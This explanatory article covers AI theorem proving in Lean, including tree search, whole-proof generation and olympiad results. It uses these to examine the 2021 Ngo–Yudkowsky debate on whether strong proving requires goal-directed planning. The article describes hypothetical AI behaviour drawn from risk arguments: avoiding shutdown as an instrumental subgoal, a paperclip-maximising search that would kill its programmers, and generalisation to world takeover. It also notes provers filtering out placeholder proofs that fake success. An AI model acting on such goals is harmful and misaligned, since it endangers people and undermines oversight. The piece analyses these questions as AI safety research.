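# AI theorem proving and olympiad mathematics as evidence about planning

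## Proofs, proof checkers and search: the background

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. It is about as old as artificial intelligence. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) count Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, as the first AI program. Olympiad problems remained out of reach for much longer, and many attempts to solve them with language models failed before July 2024. That month, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored as well as a silver medallist, as the company reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about prime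 numbers that had been open since 1859. He credited the company's model, Claude, with the crucial steps, according to the Hindustan Times in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

These results bear on a dispute about the risks of AI. Some researchers think that the hardest intellectual work requires searching for actions that will achieve a goal, and that a system good enough at such work would tend to behave like an agent with goals of its own. Success at hard mathematics might show that hard thinking needs this kind of search. Alternatively, searching for a proof that a machine can check might be an unusually harmless kind of planning, one that never involves actions outside the mathematics.

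### A formal proof, step by step

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose mixed with symbols, and other mathematicians read them and decide whether they hold. A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Most AI provers use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura developed it at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express. Lean users share a library called Mathlib, which Yang and colleagues reported in late 2024 held 161,483 theorems.

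Here is a complete Lean proof that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  cases h with
  | intro hp hq =>
    constructor
    · exact hq
    · exact hp
```

The letters p and q stand for any two statements, such as "n is even" and "n is greater than 10", and ∧ means "and". The top line states the theorem that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The assumption is called h. At this point Lean displays a proof state, which lists what is known (h) and what remains to be shown (q ∧ p).

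The lines below contain tactics, which are commands that each turn a proof state into zero or more simpler ones. The tactic `cases` splits h into two facts, hp (p holds) and hq (q holds), and leaves the goal alone. Then `constructor` splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p, because proving each one separately is enough. The tactic `exact hq` closes the goal q, since hq is a proof of q, and `exact hp` closes the goal p. No goals remain, so the proof is finished. If someone had typed `exact hp` for the goal q, Lean would have returned an error and left the proof state unchanged.

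*Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's textbook, describes tactics as instructions for building a proof term, a single expression that holds the whole argument. In the example, the core of that expression is the pair of hq and hp. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that an expression meant to be a number is one. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does this checking. The kernel is Lean's verifier, the program that accepts or rejects a proof. It checks a proof the same way whether a person, a neural network or a random number generator chose the tactics. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, a faulty tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message.

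This matters most when nobody can read the proof. Alpöge's runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified it a day after he released it, having run several independently written checkers over the code. Using several checkers reduces the risk that a kernel bug lets bad reasoning through, because a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, as *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) points out. The kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so people still have to confirm that this statement is the theorem they meant.

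### The International Mathematical Olympiad

AI developers have tested their systems most publicly on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. According to the organisers' *What is IMO?*, contestants face six problems, three on each of two consecutive days, and have four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42, and in some years none of the more than 600 contestants reaches it. About half of the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. In 2024 a gold medal required 29 points, and 58 of 609 contestants won one.

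Solutions must contain complete proofs, which human markers grade, and partial progress can earn partial credit. The IMO's *Regulations* allow writing and drawing instruments but not calculators, computers or books. They also ask that the problems be new, which helps in testing AI systems because a model tested on a new paper cannot have been trained on its solutions. But countries that propose problems must also submit solutions, so a contestant, human or machine, knows from the start that a proof exists and that a gifted teenager has some chance of finding it in one exam sitting, while a research mathematician has no such assurance.

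### Why search needs intuition

*LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) describes step-by-step proving as a search through a graph. Each proof state is a node, each tactic is an edge, and the prover moves along the edges until it reaches a state with no goals left. The simplest program would try every path. If there are 30 tactics to choose from at each state and the proof takes 10 steps, there are 30¹⁰ paths, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴. A computer that tried a thousand paths a second would need almost 19,000 years to try them all.

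If a network ranks the options and the right one is always among its top 3, that leaves 3¹⁰ paths, or 59,049, which the same computer can check in a minute.

If anything, 30 is too low. A typical search in *Learning to Reason with HOL4 tactics* (2018), which uses a different proof assistant, draws on 500 preselected tactics, and *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes the number of possible tactics at a given state as infinite. The top 3 matches a worked example in *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (2019), which introduces the prover Proverbot9001. To prove a theorem about a compiler, the network predicts three tactics, the program runs all three, and the network predicts again in each of the three resulting states.

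This arithmetic assumes that the right step is always in the top 3. If it is there only 95 per cent of the time, the chance of keeping it ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, about 60 per cent. In the other cases the program misses the proof even after searching all 59,049 paths, though it may find a different one, since many theorems have several. The number of paths also still grows quickly with the length of the proof. At 20 steps, three options a step make 3.5 billion paths.

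Modern provers therefore use two kinds of learned intuition. Given a proof state, a policy network assigns a probability to each candidate tactic, and a value network estimates how promising the state is. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the policy first learns by imitation, from pairs of a proof state and the tactic a human author used next. It adds that this intuition is local and needs a forward-looking search to produce a complete proof.

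Tree search supplies that. It is a program that explicitly builds and explores a tree of possible steps and chooses which branch to extend. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, use a common variety, Monte Carlo tree search, in a prover that runs inside Lean. Their value network estimates how many steps a proof still needs. On each pass the program starts from the theorem and walks down the tree, and where it has a choice between tactics that it has tried before, it takes the one with the highest score:

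score = γʳ + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here r is the estimated number of steps left after the tactic, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and P is the policy's probability for the tactic. N counts visits to the current state, n counts visits to this branch, and c is a weight that rises slowly with N. The γ term is large for branches that look nearly finished. The square-root term is large for tactics that the policy considers probable and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with each visit to the branch. Periodically, the policy proposes new tactics, Lean runs them, and the program discards those that fail. The program then passes the value estimates for the new states back up the tree, which changes the next pass.

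A proof is also a tree in another way, as the `constructor` step showed. Any one successful tactic is enough to settle a proof state, but when a tactic leaves two goals, the prover has to close both. Wang and colleagues rate such a pair by its harder unsolved goal. To guard against false success, their program filters out `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean users close any goal temporarily. It also replays every finished proof from the start through Lean's normal check, because a tactic can defer an obligation and make an incomplete tree look complete.

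### Whole proofs, training and thinking time

Many strong provers use whole-proof generation instead of tree search. A language model writes the complete proof in one pass, and Lean checks it afterwards. The model typically writes out a long stretch of reasoning as well, according to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026). In 2024, Yang and colleagues described tactic-by-tactic search as the design of most neural provers, with a handful of exceptions. Two years later, Wang and colleagues presented whole-proof and step-by-step systems as the two main families.

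Provers in both families can learn from the verifier. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual reward in theorem proving as plain success or failure on a completed proof. The verifier checks each proof, so no human has to mark it. In one simple scheme, expert iteration, the system attempts a stock of unsolved problems, trains on the proofs that Lean accepted, and tries again. Wang and colleagues ran five stages of this on about 25,000 competition problems. They used computation equal to 60 days on one A100 graphics processor, very little by the standards of large laboratories.

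Yang and colleagues observed that the method's gains tend to fade after a few rounds. A pass-or-fail reward also does not indicate where a failed proof went wrong, so *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds rewards for single tactics, based on where Lean reports an error.

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. An early example was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Such a model can try an approach, drop it and begin another within a single chain of thought, without a separate program to maintain a search tree. It can also work in ordinary prose instead of Lean, but then someone else has to judge the result.

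Longer chains of thought, more sampled attempts and larger search trees are all forms of test-time compute, which is computation spent on a problem after training. A verifier makes extra attempts much more useful. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of proving a theorem on any one try, its chance of at least one success in 32 independent tries is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 per cent, and Lean can identify a valid proof among the failures. Without a verifier, the user would have to check the 32 plausible proofs by hand. Because the chance of success depends on the number of attempts, results for provers usually state that number. For example, "pass@32" is the share of problems that a system solved at least once in 32 tries.

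### Three things called "planning"

People call much of this planning, and the word covers at least three activities that need separate names.

One kind of planning is exploring a space of proof states. When a tree search tries the tactic `constructor`, reaches goals that lead nowhere and goes back to try another tactic, it does look ahead. But Lean computes the exact result of every move, the program can restore any earlier state, and a bad branch wastes only computer time.

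Planning over real-world outcomes means choosing actions by predicting and ranking their effects on the world. A route-finding app does this in a small way when it estimates the arrival time by each road and picks the earliest. This requires a model of the world, here of roads and traffic, which can be wrong. A driver who gets stuck in a jam cannot restore the earlier state and try another road.

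Planning can also mean pursuing a lasting goal across situations. Someone who wants to become a doctor keeps that goal from school to university to hospital, finds a way around a failed exam, and returns to it after a year away. A navigation app doesn't do this, because it has no destination once the trip is over.

The app plans over outcomes but has no lasting goal, so a system can do one of these things without the others. Evidence that a prover explores proof states is therefore not yet evidence that it plans over outcomes or has a lasting goal. The dispute is over whether very capable systems can also do one without the others.

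The consequentialism claim is that an AI able to do the hardest intellectual work must plan over outcomes. Its proponents conclude that such an AI will tend to behave as a goal-directed agent.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will have the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An agent trying to prove theorems and an agent trying to make money would both fail if somebody switched them off.

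If both are true, a prover good enough for research mathematics is worrying to build, however well Lean checks its proofs. AI safety researchers were already debating that possibility in 2021, before any system had come close to an olympiad medal.

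## Arguments made in advance: does strong theorem proving bring goal-directed thinking?

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky began one such debate on Discord on 5 September 2021. Their subject was alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its developers intend. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, and he thought advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, was more hopeful. They spent much of the first session on theorem proving because Ngo considered it a clearer case than science in general.

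MIRI published the chat between Ngo and Yudkowsky nearly unedited, so the two are thinking aloud and their arguments are much looser than those in a paper. In emails about the chat, Yudkowsky asked Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, not to call anything in it Yudkowsky's main argument, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have made different arguments in response to other questions.

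### Handaxes and the ABC conjecture

Yudkowsky argued that once developers could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with a human's range of abilities, and scale it to dangerous levels, the world would have three months to two years at best. After that, too many groups would have it and one of them would destroy everything. Somebody would have to use an early AGI to prevent this, which he calls a pivotal act. Ngo proposed that the AI could do alignment research faster than people can. This use alarmed Ngo less than others because it meant solving intellectual problems, which seemed different from achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call the task.

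Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that the model ruled out very little. He said that if proving theorems could save the world, he would put that research ahead of all other research, although he did not know how to build even that prover safely.

Ngo had in mind a prover trained through a contest between a setter that poses theorems and a solver that tries to prove them. He expected such a system to become far better than any human at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the real world. His evidence was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but was not very agentic, meaning that it did little that looked like pursuing a goal. He said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had been unable to reason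 until developers trained them on tasks in complex reinforcement learning environments.

Yudkowsky replied with the handaxe argument, which holds that people prove theorems by reusing the abilities that let early humans chip stone into handaxes and deal with one another. He argued that someone who understood how this reuse works would find it more plausible that an AI trained to prove theorems would also become good at chipping handaxes and manipulating humans. In his view, people who don't understand the reuse predictably imagine these abilities as more separate than they are.

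Ngo pointed out the opposite error, that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any being that could see could also hear. Not knowing the mechanism therefore supports neither man's position, and the handaxe argument needs some positive account of what theorem proving and manipulation have in common.

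Yudkowsky first made a large concession by asking Ngo to imagine that aliens would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c is usually bigger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the product is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, but for 1 + 8 = 9 it is only 2 × 3 = 6. According to the conjecture, c rarely exceeds the product by much. More precisely, for any ε above zero, only finitely many such triples have c greater than the product raised to the power 1 + ε. Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof in 2012, but many number theorists do not accept it.

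Yudkowsky said that in that imaginary case, developers would have a plausible but uncertain way to save the world. They could try to build a "shallow mind" that learned an enormous number of simple proof patterns by playing against itself. It would never grasp mathematics as abstractly as people do, so it would have to compensate with a broader memory and deeper search. This design closely resembles the many later provers that combine a policy network with tree search.

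Ngo replied that he meant a different machine, one that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do and perhaps understands nothing else. The two therefore disagreed less than it first appears. Yudkowsky had already allowed for a prover that reaches a new theorem through memorised patterns and a huge search. Supporting Ngo's claim would take a prover with deep understanding and no goals outside mathematics, which is harder to recognise because a finished proof does not reveal how deeply the prover understood it.

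Ngo also thought mathematics was much more about pattern recognition than running a company is, since a chief executive needs motivation, a long memory and coherence over months. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that human mathematics is "very much about goals" because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He said even a mathematician built like GPT-3 would need an outer program to direct its search, which he compared to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. But he thought the outer program might not need to reason about itself, so a superhuman formal prover that was not an agent could be much easier to build than most other kinds of powerful AI. He acknowledged that this might turn out to be wrong.

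He ended that part of the chat by saying that he expected the likely descendants of 2021's machine learning to generalise to taking over the world once they were superhuman enough at almost any task. With theorem proving, he thought this would plausibly happen more slowly and require a higher level of skill, especially if a neural network did the pattern recognition and a separate program did the search.

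Science worried him more than theorem proving did, and Ngo guessed some of the reasons. A machine can check a formal proof, but people have to read and judge a scientific answer. An AI doing science also has to form hypotheses about the real world, which requires modeling that world. And designing an experiment means looking for a set-up that will have particular effects, which is already planning over outcomes.

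### Hard problems as search

Yudkowsky describes the common structure of such hard problems abstractly, as a search for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. If x is the input, f is the process that turns it into a result, and s is the score, the problem is to find an x that makes s(f(x)) high.

When a cat hunts, x is a pattern of signals to its muscles, f is what the cat's body and the mouse then do, and s is high if the cat catches the mouse. A prover that works in Lean fits the same formula, with x as a list of tactics, f as Lean's response to them, and s as 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.

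Yudkowsky calls this pattern consequentialism, which for him covers far more than deliberate planning. Ngo asked about someone who writes a poem while thinking only a few words ahead and still produces a highly polished whole. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that people who want to understand the danger should look at the search itself. A cat's brain may have no part that compares possible futures, but evolution shaped that brain, each failure to catch a mouse adjusts it a little further, and the resulting reflexes all help the cat catch mice. By the same reasoning, whole-proof generation could still count as search, because training has adjusted the language model towards producing proofs that Lean accepts.

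The danger, in his view, comes from the strength of the search. If an AI is looking for whatever will produce the most paperclips, and killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, a strong enough search will find that option, however the search works inside. To make the point without referring to minds, he suggested imagining a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips later. The machine would have no desires but would be just as deadly.

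### Does shared machinery bring shared goals?

Even if Yudkowsky is right that theorem proving and manipulation draw on the same machinery, getting from that machinery to goals takes another step, as his own analogy shows. He said that nobody could train a system to drive red cars well without bringing it close to being able to drive blue cars, because the two tasks have so much in common. This analogy is about ability, and Yudkowsky accepted that a system able to drive a blue car might never do so. He worried that the system would need little more to start driving blue cars if something inside it ever turned towards them.

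When the two resumed on 8 September, Ngo described a planner that only answers hypothetical questions. Given a situation and a goal, it writes a plan but never acts. Yudkowsky thought this would be noticeably less dangerous but still dangerous, because a user could describe the real world to it. The same planner that had seemed harmless would then, without any internal change, produce plans for real events, some of which could be fatal. He also doubted that training would produce exactly that planner. Natural selection rewarded humans for spreading their genes, but humans do not explicitly try to spread them as much as possible. Training on hypothetical questions might likewise produce a system with goals beyond hypothetical questions.

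In the first session Ngo had made a different argument, that training produces the traits it rewards. An agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might be excellent at them and still forget what it was doing if someone ran it for a month, because nothing had rewarded a longer memory. He expected self-awareness to depend on training in the same way. Yudkowsky's counterexample was Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. The tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. The example shows that one trait can extend beyond what training covered, but reading longer text is very different from acquiring a new goal.

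Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to their main disagreement when Ngo said that an AI could have a little ability to reason about its effects on the world, or a lot, depending on its training data. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered much less than the underlying mechanism. He said that asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not very different from asking it for a hundred million, because nearly all the difficulty lies in being able to make the first. If planning over real-world outcomes works the same way, a system that can do a little of it has most of what it needs to do a lot. But if the ability is more like physical strength, developers can stop well short of the dangerous amount. Neither man offered evidence that would settle which view is right.

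After MIRI published the chat, one reader objected to the handaxe example in the comments. Evolution never selected humans for proving theorems, so they have no part of the brain that specialises in it and must use abilities that evolved for something else. This would be true whether mathematics requires general abilities or a narrow mathematical organ could do it better, so the human case is weak evidence about which of these holds. The commenter still gave it some weight, because it shows that at least one kind of mind that proves theorems also reasons about people.

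The handaxe argument also depends on a machine progressing from mathematical ability to general ability. The human record contains no example of this, because humans had general brains before they did mathematics.

The same commenter objected to Yudkowsky's remark that every AI output has effects in the world. A program that plays Pac-Man has such effects too, but the best possible Pac-Man strategy harms nobody. The question is then when an AI's subject matter changes so that its best strategies involve people. In this respect, a formal prover looks like the Pac-Man program. Yudkowsky had already partly agreed, telling Ngo that pure mathematics lacks important features of problems about "Earthly objects". But he would not grant that a prover's cognitive machinery would stay confined to mathematics, and the Pac-Man example gives no reason to think that it would. Pac-Man is simple enough to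 play superbly without general abilities, but people disagree about whether research mathematics can be done without them.

Another commenter distinguished two meanings of "consequentialist". An "outcome pump" is anything that reliably brings about some outcome, as judged by outside observers. A consequentialist in the narrower sense has beliefs, predicts what its actions will lead to and chooses among them on that basis, or at least something in its history did so. The commenter took MIRI to be claiming that only consequentialists in this narrower sense can be outcome pumps, though fires and black holes are outcome pumps of a sort and have no beliefs.

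Yudkowsky responded by setting the narrower notion aside for the time being. He wanted to discuss powerful outcome pumps before discussing how they pump outcomes, much as a physicist can understand work before studying any particular engine. The commenter suspected that people had actually come to understand work only after thinking hard about engines.

This reply makes the case against theorem provers harder to build. If the outcome is what counts, a prover reliably produces accepted proofs, which are not alarming in themselves. To find the prover alarming, one has to argue that it contains something that could also bring about other outcomes. That is a claim about how the prover works, the question Yudkowsky wanted to postpone.

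### Could a theorem prover solve alignment?

If a superhuman prover might be safe, someone could try to use it. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) invited the public to put questions on 2 March 2022 to Yudkowsky, Ngo, Shah, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Nate Soares of MIRI, who had moderated the original debate. In the discussion that followed, one person asked why a good theorem prover couldn't solve at least part of alignment.

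The questioner had in mind inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may pursue something other than the objective its developers trained it on. Perhaps people could write a mathematical statement that some method of optimising never creates other optimisers that turn against the original objective. A prover could then find a proof, which would include the method. The prover would not need to know about the universe or the people in it.

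The questioner suggested that this might fail because nobody could state the theorem, because a proof wouldn't help much, or because the search for the proof would itself be dangerous, since a program that studies optimisers is likely to have some running inside it. The answer was that the main obstacle was stating the theorem. Since nobody could do that, the danger from the search, which was real but minor, hardly mattered.

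A longer reply explained why. Let A be the set of possible actions and O the set of possible outcomes. A description of the world is a function from A to O, because it gives the outcome of each action. An agent can be thought of as a function f that takes such a description and returns an action, so its type is (A → O) → A. The next step is to try to write a theorem that would make f safe.

The obvious requirement is that f, given a true description of the world, always picks the best action. Argmax meets this requirement by checking every action and taking the best, but no computer could do that for the real world. A better requirement is that f picks a reasonably good action within a fixed budget of computing time. Even if a prover produced such a function, somebody would still have to supply the true description of the world and a way to judge how good each outcome is. Physicists do not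 have a complete theory of the universe. Even if they did, a useful description would have to be much coarser than the theory, and working out what follows from each action would still be hard. Anyone who could do all of that would already have solved most of alignment and would have little left for the prover to do.

Another reply gave the example of an AGI that invents whatever technology it needs to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. According to that reply, anyone who can state as a theorem that the AGI will do this has done "250% of the work" of aligning an AGI.

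The questioner then made a more modest request, for a method that would reliably make an AI pursue the goal it was given, including the strawberry goal. The questioner considered this progress even if the AI destroyed the world in the process, and thought that nobody could at present build even a paperclip maximiser on purpose. This version avoids the hardest part of the strawberry problem because it doesn't require defining what people value. It still requires an exact mathematical definition of pursuing a goal, and the questioner admitted not knowing what optimisation really is.

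These replies argue that even a safe prover wouldn't be much use against the threat Yudkowsky had in mind. A formal prover is both safe and of limited use for this purpose because it takes in statements written in a language like Lean, and nobody can write the real world in Lean. A user therefore can't hand it the real world, as Yudkowsky imagined doing with the hypothetical planner. A prover that reads and writes ordinary prose can take in a description of a company or a laboratory as easily as a geometry problem, so this reason for thinking a prover safe doesn't apply to it.

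### What each side expected

Ngo wanted to know whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism could be wrong in any way that people might notice. In a comment reproduced in Shah and Yudkowsky's published discussion, he asked for impressive advance predictions to help him tell whether it was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He considered consequentialism closer to probability theory, which people trust even though it never predicted anything like the planet that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In his view, the useful question was how anyone knows that a real system resembles the abstraction.

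Some good concepts do work that way. But working that way also makes it hard to find experimental evidence against the idea, so a harmless superhuman prover would not refute it.

In their second published session, Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that the argument about consequentialism might be correct but still misleading, because something else could happen first. He thought this had happened to an argument Yudkowsky had made years earlier, that AI might gain power very quickly by improving itself. Both accepted that researchers had since got powerful systems by another route, largely by using far more computing power. Yudkowsky said his old argument was still true within its own domain. He agreed that another surprise was possible but asked why anyone should expect it in this particular case. Later in the session, Ngo suggested that humans still pursue outcomes in new environments only because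 they can reflect on how they do it, or because the new environments closely resemble the old ones. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and simple patterns generalise widely.

A commenter in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* quotes Ngo's later view that Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence were not too implausible, but were not compelling enough to justify how heavily he relied on them. Shah took a position between the two. He agreed that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning and that this reasoning is a major source of danger. But he expected AI systems to develop it gradually, as their rules of thumb became less shallow, and he suspected that Yudkowsky expected a more sudden change.

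The debate does contain some forecasts, most of them hedged. Ngo expected that:

- An AI trained to prove theorems could go far beyond human level without goals about real-world outcomes.
- Systems trained to answer questions, with little other contact with the world, would lack many of the traits needed to pursue goals in it, such as self-awareness and a long memory.
- AI would probably be strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower work such as alignment research, before it was strongly superhuman at seeking power.

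Yudkowsky expected that:

- A system with shallow patterns, a very large memory and a deep search might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach.
- Even a mathematician built like GPT-3 would need an outer program to direct its search.
- Skill at theorem proving would plausibly turn into dangerous general ability more slowly than skill at profitable or world-saving tasks.
- Simply making models like GPT-3 larger would probably not produce AGI, and the systems that did become dangerous would probably be ones that grow more capable when someone lets them search for longer.

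## Is searching for a proof the same as planning in the world?

Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement depends partly on how much searching for a proof resembles planning in the world. The Markov decision process, a mathematical framework, can describe both, so they can be compared piece by piece.

### Proof search as a decision process

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward. The reward is a number that depends on what happens. For a taxi driver, the state includes the positions of the taxi and the traffic, the actions are turns, the transitions are uncertain because a road may be blocked, and the reward is the fare. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy earns the highest total reward on average. "Markov" means the present state contains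 everything from the past that matters for the future.

In proof search, a state is the set of goals still open, with the facts known for each. An action is a tactic, and Lean computes the next state. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and adds two final states, one for success and one for failure. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) instead gave DeepMind's AlphaProof a reward of −1 for every tactic, which favours short proofs.

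The state has to include every open goal because one tactic can create several. If it held only one, a prover could close that goal and appear to have finished while others remained. Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) give this reason in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*.

Here is the earlier example again, now stated as "p and q implies q and p", so that the prover first has to assume that p and q hold:

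```
State 0    goal:  p ∧ q → q ∧ p
   |
   |  intro h
   v
State 1    known: h : p ∧ q          goal: q ∧ p
   |
   |--- exfalso --->  known: h : p ∧ q    goal: False
   |                  DEAD END
   |  cases h
   v
State 2    known: hp : p, hq : q     goal: q ∧ p
   |
   |  constructor
   v
State 3    known: hp : p, hq : q     goals: q  AND  p

|       |
                                   exact hq |       | exact hp

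v       v

closed   closed

Done       no goals left             reward: 1
```

State 1 needs only one branch that works, while State 3 needs both.

The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with False, which is never true. This helps when the known facts contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Imperial College London's *exfalso*, a guide to the tactic, warns that otherwise it leaves an unsolvable goal. Here p could be "2 is even" and q could be "3 is odd", which are both true and so don't lead to a contradiction. Lean accepts the tactic anyway, and the prover can keep making legal moves in that branch, such as `cases h`, without ever finishing it. Although Lean reports an illegal step at once, it doesn't report that a legal step was useless.

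A prover can also learn when to backtrack. *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same theorem to show a bad step that isn't fatal. Splitting an easy goal into two cases leaves three goals open instead of two, although a single simplifying tactic would have closed the original. The system keeps every partial attempt in its state, so it can choose to return to an older one as an action, and it learns when to do so. It proved 132 of 268 test theorems, with ten seconds for each.

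Sonoda and colleagues use the framework to separate the existence of a proof from the chance of finding it. Let V be the probability that a given policy reaches a state with no goals left when the prover may call Lean at most B times. They show that the best possible policy has a V of 1 if a proof exists within B calls and 0 otherwise. With only the tactics in the diagram, the shortest proof takes five steps, so the best V is 1 when B is 5 and 0 when B is 4. A policy that chooses `exfalso` half the time at State 1, makes no other mistakes and cannot go back has a V of 0.5 however large B is.

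The framework is so flexible that fitting it isn't enough to show that proof search is planning. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, the state is the proof text so far, each action adds a tactic to the end, and Lean affects only the reward. Writing any text one word at a time can be described the same way.

### The case that it is planning

Theorem proving and planning share much of their early history. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon followed the Logic Theorist with the General Problem Solver, a program based on means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a subgoal. For example, someone who wants to be in another city might choose to take the train, and getting to the station would then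 be a subgoal. *Readings in Planning* (Allen, Hendler and Tate, 1990) collects the main papers on planning, and its chapter "Beginnings" includes a paper on the General Problem Solver and two whose titles describe applying theorem proving to problem solving.

Cordell Green of the Stanford Research Institute wrote one of those two. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, made plans for a robot by proving theorems. One example has three axioms:

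1. In state s₁, the object is at b.
2. If the object is at b in some state, then it is at c in the state that results from pushing it from b to c.
3. If the object is at c in some state, then it is at d in the state that results from pushing it from c to d.

Green's program, QA3, then tried to prove that there is a state in which the object is at d. It assumed the opposite and derived a contradiction. While doing so, it kept track of which state would serve as the answer, filling in the last push first and then the one before it. It ended with:

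s = push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁))

Read from the inside out, this is a plan to push the object from b to c and then to d. The proof that a suitable state exists also gives the steps for reaching it.

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, at the same institute, wrote the planner STRIPS for a robot called Shakey. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), they recall that Green's work had drawn their attention to the frame problem, which is the difficulty of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged. If a robot pushes one box, the other boxes stay where they are, but a theorem prover can't conclude this unless an axiom implies it. In STRIPS, each action had a list of facts it made true and a list of facts it made false, and the program assumed that nothing else changed. STRIPS still used a theorem prover to test whether the goal held in a given state. When the proof failed, it looked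 for actions that would supply the missing facts, so the failed proof provided the "difference" that means-ends analysis requires.

Fikes and Nilsson define the classical planning problem as finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into a goal state, in a world that only one agent changes. Proof search in Lean meets that definition. AlphaProof also uses a planning algorithm, adapted from AlphaZero's search, with tactics in place of moves in chess or Go.

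This establishes that proof search is planning in the sense of exploring a space of states. Green's program supports a stronger claim, because it used a general theorem-proving method to plan over real-world outcomes once someone gave it axioms about objects and places. This fits Yudkowsky's worry about a planner that answers hypothetical questions, since the same method worked for both logic and the robot. But people had to write the axioms, and Fikes and Nilsson found that difficult even for a robot that pushed boxes around a few rooms.

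### The case that it differs in kind

When the robot Shakey carried out its plans, the results often differed from what STRIPS had predicted, because its model of the world was wrong or its movements were imprecise. Fikes and Nilsson therefore added a program that checked, after each step, whether the facts the rest of the plan relied on were true. They write that few researchers had studied this problem because most had worked on chess, puzzles and theorem proving, where they could assume that actions would have exactly the results the model predicted. A prover can find out what a tactic does by running it in Lean, so it doesn't need to predict the result. Someone thinking of selling a house can't sell it just to see what happens, so they need some idea of the market first.

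Trying a step to see what it does is harmless only if the program can undo it. AlphaProof can resume its search from any proof state it has visited. Hubert and colleagues explain that, unlike earlier AlphaZero systems, it never has to commit to a step before it has found a whole proof, and they compare theorem proving to "a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment". Individual tactics can still lose information. For example, the *Tactics* chapter of Lean's textbook takes the goal 2 + 3 = 5, which is easy to prove, and uses the tactic `generalize` to replace the 3 with an arbitrary number x. The new goal, 2 + x = 5, is unprovable. The search program can return to its saved copy of the old state, which a builder who has knocked down the wrong wall can't do.

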